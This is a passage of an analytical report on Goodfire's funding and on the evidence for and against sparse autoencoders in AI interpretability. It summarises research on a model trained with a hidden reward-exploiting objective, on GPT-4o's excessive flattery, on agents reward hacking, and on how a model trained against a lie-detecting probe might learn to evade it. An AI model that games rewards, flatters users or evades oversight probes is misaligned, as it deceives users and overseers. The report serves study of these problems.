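score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A steered model that talked only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero if it ignored the question.

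Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
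| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means, a simple technique, had mostly failed to steer Claude when Templeton and colleagues tried it with very few examples. With 144 examples per concept, it did better than SAEs at both steering and detecting concepts. Even a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, detected concepts far better than the SAE features chosen by label.

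The results for the larger model were especially awkward for a company selling steering. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.16. If that pattern continued, customers would have less reason to use SAE steering as models improved.

The poor scores were partly due to the automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged often described single tokens and missed more abstract concepts. Using labelled examples to choose features recovered most of the lost detection performance but did not improve steering. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published results suggesting that the original scores were too low, but this was 13 months after the Series A, so investors could not have relied on them.

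Open Philanthropy funded some of the research behind AxBench, and two of its grantees, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, were co-authors. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to fund a test that could have shown dictionary learning to work poorly, which makes it unlikely that funders simply followed Anthropic's enthusiasm.

### Features that depend on a random starting point

An SAE starts training with random weights. If a model has one true list of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn much the same list whatever their starting weights. Conjecture's researchers reasoned this way in 2022, when their SAEs of different sizes often learned different features. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose ran a cleaner test by changing only the random starting weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

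They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match and the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, the model in Goodfire's research preview, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent.

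Training more SAEs helped less than one might expect. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features still had clear meanings. In a comparison of two SAEs, one had a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other had nothing like it.

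The amount of disagreement depended on the SAEs' design and training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more often than those that keep a fixed number of active features, and longer training also increased agreement. Larger SAEs agreed less, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a big enough dictionary will contain every feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, and that other ways may be just as good.

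If a safety auditor searches an SAE for features that indicate deception and finds none, a second SAE trained from a different starting point might still contain one. This matters a great deal to the auditor but hardly at all to a customer who wants a pirate feature, because any feature that produces pirate speech will do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later made the problem look worse by reporting that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the known features in artificial data. Conjecture's SAEs had recovered almost all the features in the artificial data used in 2022, so success on one such dataset is evidently a poor guide to success on another.

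### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Besides steering, Goodfire had suggested that customers could use features to build fast, cheap classifiers. In February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a New York location was in Manhattan.

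For the SAE version, the researchers found the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this with five standard methods trained on the original activations, including a linear probe. With so many methods and tasks, an SAE would sometimes win by luck, so they imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new examples. They tested whether this practitioner would do better with SAEs among the options than without them.

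With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, since the advantage of SAEs ought to appear when conditions are difficult. They tried four kinds of difficulty:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** as few as 5 per cent of the examples in one class.
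- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Changed conditions:** new examples that differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

SAEs gave no overall improvement in any of them, and often did worse than a linear probe when conditions changed. They looked more useful for exposing mistakes in a dataset, but the researchers found simpler methods that exposed the same mistakes. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team "really wanted SAEs to win" and was discouraged to see promising results disappear whenever it looked hard for a strong alternative.

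Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in March. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks held back from training. They also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

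The linear probe was almost perfect on the new material, scoring above 0.999 on the scale used in AxBench's detection test. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new material. The team had expected the combination to do better, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

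Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new material than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

SAEs did prove useful for finding a flaw in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

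The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It said that its own result alone would not have justified this, but that several groups had now found that SAEs fell short on different tasks. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes should be easier to find. It thought the field was probably investing too much in them, though it still expected them to help with exploring mysterious failures and perhaps with auditing models.

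The February and March studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But any bias probably favoured SAEs, since DeepMind had released Gemma Scope the previous summer and had good reason to want its SAEs to work.

### Anthropic's more encouraging results

Anthropic published its own evidence in March, and the first of its two main results came from a kind of test that the other groups had not tried. Sam Marks, who had moved to Anthropic from David Bau's laboratory, and his colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a second model that scores its answers, and this scoring model can have flaws that the first can exploit. Marks and his colleagues taught their model about a list of supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of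 them. It then began to exploit others on the list.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to find out what was wrong, and three of the teams succeeded. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published the following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Those tools included SAEs.

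This was a much better test of discovery than the deception example in the Sonnet paper, where the researchers already knew what to look for. But it did not measure how much SAEs contributed, because the three successful teams could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. A team with the training data but no SAE might have done just as well. Anthropic had also planted the objective, and one that arises naturally could be harder to find.

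Anthropic's second result was a pair of papers on circuit tracing, which follows the steps between a prompt and an answer. The researchers used transcoders, which are related to SAEs, to work out which features influenced which others. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

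They also found that Claude planned rhymes in advance when writing poetry and used some of the same concepts in different languages. The Sonnet work had identified concepts without explaining how the model used them, and these papers addressed that gap. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding even a short prompt could take hours.

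Anthropic's results do not contradict the unfavourable tests, which mostly measured how well SAEs could detect or produce concepts that researchers had named in advance. By April 2025 the scientific case for funding interpretability as a method of investigation was reasonable, but the case for funding SAEs as a way to control or monitor chatbots was much weaker, and those were among the main uses Goodfire offered customers.

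### The Series A

Menlo Ventures led the round. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the other investors included Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons. Mehta's profile for Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, gives a valuation of $200 million. That would mean the investors bought a quarter of the company if the figure includes the new money, or a fifth if it doesn't.

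Sales of Ember can't explain such a price. Even at the higher rates of August 2025, about 4,000 customers would have had to use the larger model up to the limit for a year to spend that much. Goodfire also had another source of income. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* reported that it sent teams to help client organisations understand and control their models, and that Fortune 500 companies had been making enquiries.

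Deedy Das of Menlo, who joined Goodfire's board, made much the same case as at the seed round. He asked whether readers would be comfortable on a plane if they didn't know how the autopilot behaved. He told Fast Company that companies could not use current models for some sensitive work in law and finance because they could not see why a model made its decisions. This is a plausible account of what customers want, but it doesn't show that SAEs could explain a decision well enough for a court or a bank.

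Das's case also relied heavily on the team, which he called the best one to solve the problem. It now included Lee Sharkey, who had supervised the early SAE work on the Pythia models. As evidence of progress, Menlo Ventures cited Ember, the work on Evo 2 and Goodfire's study of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Goodfire had released two SAEs for R1 that month and, according to SiliconANGLE, said they helped explain how the model reduces errors in its answers. Das wrote that no other laboratory had been able to interpret R1.

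Goodfire said it would spend the money on research and on developing Ember. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, argued that nobody knew how to fix AI models because nobody understood how they fail. In the announcement, Goodfire promised that users could "precisely shape" a model's behaviour. But Ho told Fast Company that intervention in a model's thinking "remains crude and at a high level and not precise".

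That remark was the closest anyone came to acknowledging the evidence against SAE steering. Neither Goodfire's announcement nor Menlo's mentioned AxBench, the probing study or DeepMind's change of priorities. Funding announcements are partly advertisements, so these omissions are weak evidence about what the investors knew. Terms are also usually settled weeks before a round becomes public, so DeepMind's report may have come too late to affect them, but AxBench had come out more than two months before the announcements.

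Goodfire's researchers knew about the problems, since Sharkey was the lead author of a review that described many of them. They may have told investors that the company could move to better methods if SAEs failed. That would have been a sensible reason to invest despite the tests, and it would explain why Das emphasized the team so much.

At least one investor, Work-Bench, relied more on personal acquaintance than on experimental results. In *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*, written after a later round, the firm attributed its investment to "community & long-term conviction". It had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, RippleMatch.

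By that August at the latest, an investor could have learned about the dispute without reading technical papers. Contrary Research listed the strong disagreement over interpretability's effectiveness among the main risks to Goodfire, and noted that the difficulty of validating its claims favoured alternatives such as linear probes.

### Anthropic's stake and Amodei's essay

Goodfire was the first company in which Anthropic invested directly. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo disclosed how much Anthropic invested. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* points out that Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in March, partly for interpretability research. Goodfire's entire round was about 1.4 per cent of that sum, so Anthropic could have supplied a large part of it without committing much of its money.

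Anthropic's investment was probably worth more to Goodfire as an endorsement than as money. Amodei said in the announcement that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and Menlo presented Anthropic's participation as a "show of conviction". Other investors had some reason to take it seriously, because Anthropic understood the methods better than almost anyone and could judge Goodfire's work. But Amodei's statement was about the field and gave no reason to think that Goodfire in particular would succeed.

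Amodei explained his reasoning in the essay, which was online by 24 April, when Reece (2025) recommended it on his blog. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with other faults. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

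Amodei thought success was likely, so his argument does not depend on a small chance of an enormous return. He based his optimism mainly on circuit tracing and the hidden-objective experiment, and admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. He did not discuss the tests in which SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods. He urged Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability without mentioning that its team had just found SAEs disappointing.

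Amodei also overstated one of Anthropic's results. He wrote that researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of the features in the largest SAE were in use.

Amodei said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" commercially, especially in industries where customers place a high value on explanations. His example was mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. He suggested that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest in interpretability themselves. He added that Anthropic was also "investing in interpretability startups". It had made its first such investment a week earlier.

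The essay, in which Anthropic's chief executive calls for more investment in interpretability, ends by thanking Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, and others for comments on a draft. Anthropic had by then invested in Goodfire. This was not improper, but the two companies' optimism should not count as two independent opinions.

### The argument over interpretability's record

On 15 May, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole approach was mistaken. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model takes up terabytes of storage. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they argued, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation must also leave out unusual cases,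 which are often the dangerous ones.

They supported this with a history of disappointments, of which SAEs were the latest. One older technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model performed one task, and its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns on more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent".

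Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is strong, and it fits DeepMind's results, in which combinations of SAE features did worst on unfamiliar prompts. Their account of the history is less fair. They wrote that DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but its team had said this only about fundamental SAE research and planned to continue other interpretability work. They also left out Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment and circuit tracing.

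Their preferred alternative was representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks had helped to develop. AxBench had tested a technique from the paper that introduced representation engineering. It scored 0.127 for steering, below the SAEs' 0.165, and only slightly above them for detection. Other methods that work on whole activations did much better, so the general idea may still be sound, but the evidence against SAEs did not by itself support representation engineering.

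Hendrycks and Hiscott ended by arguing that the attention given to the field should depend on its record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They offered no evidence about how grantmakers decide, and Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, had published its own doubts three months earlier. The criticism fits Goodfire's Series A better, since Menlo had cited Anthropic's involvement as a reason for confidence.

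Two defences of the field followed that summer or soon after, neither of which named Hendrycks or Hiscott. On 8 August, Potts (2025) answered several common objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He had co-written AxBench, one source of the disappointing results, but he was writing for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He responded to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand by saying that people design them and can inspect every part, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up studying. He also listed cases in which studying a network's workings had led to better networks, beginning with an image classifier in 2013.

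Potts largely conceded the point on safety. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering after an update in April 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability played no part. Potts wrote that he still could not point to a safety success for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He advised the field to diversify away from safety.

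In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho drew the opposite lesson from the same episode. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release but could not say what. Ho argued that better tools might have let them trace that impression to a specific change in the model. Both Ho and Potts could be right, since Potts was describing what interpretability had achieved so far. Ho did not estimate how likely the better tools were to be developed, an estimate investors needed to value Goodfire.

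Ho defended SAEs as proof that models contain many concepts people can recognise, which the unfavourable tests had not contradicted. He did not respond to the evidence that simpler methods often work better, but said Goodfire was developing alternatives to SAEs. He also said that probably fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full time, so a lack of results might reflect a lack of effort. He admitted that "success is not guaranteed", but thought the possible benefits were too large to give up and called for "radically more investment".

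## 2026: Goodfire's $150 million round, new methods and rival companies

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation. Contrary Research puts its valuation less than ten months earlier at $200 million. In the meantime, Goodfire's researchers had been moving away from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) behind Ember, and the main language-model result the company now showed investors came from probes.

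### The Series B

B Capital, which had also invested in the Series A, led the round. As a shareholder, it may have seen unpublished results. The press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), lists Juniper Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons and Wing as returning investors. The new investors were DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose foundation, Schmidt Sciences, had supported Transluce. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 12 per cent of the company.

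The list doesn't include Anthropic, but it ends with "and others" and also leaves out Work-Bench, which had backed both earlier rounds, so Anthropic may or may not have invested again. Neither the press release nor Goodfire's own announcement of the Series B mentions Anthropic, whereas Menlo had publicly cited the connection at the Series A.

Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, pointed to his experience as a senior executive at Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. He said he had watched thousands of teams there monitor their models without understanding why the models behaved as they did. This is better evidence of demand than the McKinsey survey Goodfire cited in 2024, because Erlich had sold tools to the people who might buy Goodfire's. However, it doesn't show that Goodfire could solve those teams' problem.

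The press release also described Goodfire as one of the "neolabs", research companies pursuing ideas that the largest laboratories have neglected, and as betting on a "paradigm shift" in how people build AI. An investor who accepted that description could justify investing even if success seemed unlikely, as long as success would be worth far more than $1.25 billion.

The product had changed too. Ember had let any developer steer a Llama model for a few cents. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" that the company used for its own research and shared with a few selected customers. It was designed to shape and monitor models and to extract scientific knowledge from them. The announcement names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. By late 2026 Goodfire was offering a product called Silico, with versions for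 language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's new approach, which it calls intentional design, uses interpretability during training to influence what a model learns. Unlike steering with Ember, it changes the model's weights.

In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, a list of how each number in the network should change to reduce the error on an example. Developers choose the examples and later test the finished model, but they have little idea what the model learns from each example. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compares this way of training to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

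His illustration is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath's team used an SAE to score each feature:

score_i = average over tokens of f_i × (d_i · g)

Here f_i is the feature's activity on a token, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient at that layer. A score far from zero means the example would push on that feature. Pirate features stood out, as expected, but so did features for encouraging language and for sentences beginning with "So", which are unrelated to either lesson.

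A developer could then, in principle, keep the maths and reject the pirate talk. McGrath reports that the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model learns to represent the same habit in another way. He writes that other algorithms succeed by not "fighting backprop", but does not explain how Goodfire's algorithms work. He imagines a language model eventually reviewing every training example and deciding, according to written principles, what the new model should learn from each.

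McGrath acknowledged that this was still far off. Goodfire's techniques could shape fairly simple behaviours, and he wrote that everything depends on interpretability tools that still need a lot of work. He also proposed judging those tools by whether using them makes training produce the intended result. Researchers had struggled since 2023 to find a satisfactory way to measure whether an SAE was working, and this test would at least measure something customers care about.

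### Fewer hallucinations

The main demonstration concerned hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They started with a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether they were true. The researchers used these verdicts to train probes on Gemma's activations, and built the probes into a four-step system:

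1. While Gemma writes, one probe marks each checkable claim and another estimates the chance that it is false.
2. If that chance is high, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Two more probes, one for withdrawals and one for corrections, score Gemma's response.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely, adjusts Gemma's weights.

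These probes are slightly more complex than linear probes because they combine information from several tokens, but they are not SAEs. The paper calls what they detect "features", a looser use of the word than Anthropic's.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
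| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals dealt with false claims directly | 13 |

Goodfire's funding announcement was generous in crediting "interpretability-informed training" with halving hallucinations. Without the monitoring system, the retrained model achieved only the first 10 points of that reduction. Gemma with the monitor and inserted corrections, but without retraining, already made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims. Retraining accounted for most of the remaining gain, because the other addition, choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections, made only a slight difference.

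The monitor caught only 56 per cent of the hallucinations, though 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. Of those the monitor caught, Gemma corrected 22 per cent, properly withdrew 36 per cent and mishandled the rest.

Still, the probes beat a reasonable alternative, which SAEs had mostly failed to do in 2025. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose the best of 256 attempts at a correction, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own written grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that it could not report when prompted. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

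The researchers checked several ways the improvement might be illusory. The retrained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, which may explain a little of the larger reduction. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One remaining weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would have learned the same error and Gemini would have marked it correct. The team audited examples by hand to reduce this risk.

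The public could not check any of this on the day of the funding announcement, when McGrath's essay still described the paper as forthcoming. Investors may well have seen the results privately.

### An Alzheimer's biomarker

Goodfire's other main result came from medicine. Prima Mente, a healthcare company and one of Goodfire's first customers, had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. The scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length could help diagnose the disease.

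Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. If the finding holds up, it would be more impressive than the earlier work on Evo 2, where the features mostly matched what biologists already knew. It would also extend McGrath's work at DeepMind, where he and his co-authors extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

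Finding that a model relies on fragment length is only the first step in establishing it as a biomarker. Fragment length might differ between patients and healthy people because of the disease, or because a clinic stored one group's blood samples differently. The model would have learned to use either difference. Goodfire's funding announcement gives no accuracy figures, and an investor would have wanted to know how well fragment length alone identified patients at clinics that had not supplied training data.

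The commercial argument is also stronger here than with chatbots, because a drug company might pay a great deal for the discovery of one new biological mechanism. Goodfire had already announced partnerships in materials science in July 2025 and genomic medicine in September 2025.

### Training against the detector

Many safety researchers are uneasy about using interpretability in training at all. Suppose a probe detects lying, and developers train a model to avoid triggering it. The model might stop lying, or it might learn to lie in a way that the probe misses. The probe would give the same reading in both cases, but in the second it would no longer detect the model's lies.

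McGrath accepted that simple versions of the method have this problem. He answered that in the hallucination experiment, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The probes did not read the new model's own activations during training, so it could raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging those activations. After training, the researchers ran the probes on the new model's own activations and found that the probes selected good corrections just as well as before.

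This is good evidence that a probe can keep working through some training, but it comes from one fairly small model, one behaviour and 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The frozen copy does not stop a model from learning to write text that misleads the probes, and Prasad and colleagues thought it plausible that the safeguard would fail under further training. Hallucination may also be an easy case, since a model usually gains nothing by hiding a mistaken date. A model that earned rewards by deceiving people would have more to gain from evading the probes.

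McGrath considered another objection more fundamental. Dario Amodei had hoped to use interpretability as an independent check on models trained by other means. If developers also used interpretability tools in training, the tools might lose their value as a check, just as an exam can't show what pupils know if their teacher has coached them on its questions. McGrath proposed using different tools for the two jobs. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they run on every example. A final inspection happens once, so it could use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model for a long time.

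He conceded that the separation might be incomplete, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. A model that learned to evade one might therefore evade the others. He also wrote that all the proposed solutions were hypothetical and would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model. The hallucination experiment tested only whether the same probes kept working, so it leaves open whether a separate set of tools could still find problems that nobody had trained against.

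### Weights and curved shapes

An SAE describes a model's activations, which change with every input. Lee Sharkey and his colleagues at Goodfire have been working on the weights, which stay the same after training and do the actual computing. Their 2025 method, stochastic parameter decomposition or SPD, splits each table of weights into simple parts that add up to the original:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction, v_c, and adds one output direction, u_c. Researchers then remove parts to see whether the model's output changes, according to SiliconANGLE. If it doesn't, the model wasn't using those parts on that input. SPD looks for a set of parts such that the model needs only a few at a time.

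Because a model by definition computes with its weights, this could help show how it uses its concepts, which SAEs mostly did not do. McGrath expected weight-based methods to matter especially for intentional design, because training changes the weights.

In its 2026 work on "neural geometry", Goodfire questions another assumption behind SAEs, that a model represents each concept as a single direction. Some concepts seem to form curved shapes. For example, the days of the week can lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE might find seven separate features and miss the circle that connects them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam explain why the company moved from SAEs to studying these shapes. McGrath admits in his essay that nobody yet knows how to describe or use them without a lot of effort.

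Goodfire kept using probes for monitoring. In September 2026 it published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, about agents that cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task. Its researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating and built probes to detect it as it happens. One of the researchers was Atticus Geiger, whose earlier work Open Philanthropy had funded.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

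The most direct challenge to dictionary learning also came from inside Goodfire. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, an employee who had advised the company at its founding, published a 26,000-word essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If he is right, the main reason for training SAEs on language models disappears.

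Cammarata helped produce that evidence. At OpenAI, he and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. He and Olah had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published example.

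The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small networks learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition explained the earlier difficulty, the small networks should have packed unrelated things together instead.

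He thinks most apparent muddle in language models comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's original function branches into related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated.

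Cammarata's team examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as Transluce had done. They estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes the contrast with the much less encouraging result in *Towards Monosemanticity* to newer models and better tools, but warns that his percentages depend on how much weak activity a researcher includes and what qualifies as one job. In a summary of the essay, Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, notes a further claim that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

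*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. It also reports three sceptical responses. Chris Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical safety research, wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found it interesting but thought it did not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. He also objected that Cammarata stretched the meaning of "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

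Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and he calls the argument a working hypothesis. During OpenAI's talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly drawn to Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They tested sparsity on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

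In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this figure left out one expert that is always active. With it included, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 8. The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three conventional model families the group tested.

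Both sets of results can be true, and together they may explain why Hilton and Cammarata disagree so sharply. A researcher may be able to say what almost any single neuron does and still be unable to follow how 286,000 of them produce the next word. The new measurements don't test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate, because they cover only the number of neurons and not what the neurons mean. The group planned to test the labels next. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but noted that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to private models whose designs are secret.

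The essay could be good news for Goodfire's investors, even though it undermines the method behind the company's first product. Studying neurons directly saves the cost of training SAEs or transcoders. But Goodfire would find it hard to keep this advantage to itself, because anyone with an open model can study its neurons, as Transluce had already done.

### Smaller companies

Other startups have raised much smaller sums to make AI models easier to understand or control. None of those below uses dictionary learning as its main method.

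| Company | Date | Sum | Main funder | Method | Dictionary learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap Laboratories | April 2023 | $195,000 grant | Long-Term Future Fund | Interpretability tools that work on many kinds of model | No |
| Martian | November 2023 | $9 million | NEA | Predicting how models will behave, to send each request to the most suitable one | No |
| Guide Labs | November 2024 | About $9 million | Initialized Capital | Training new models to use concepts that people can recognise | No |
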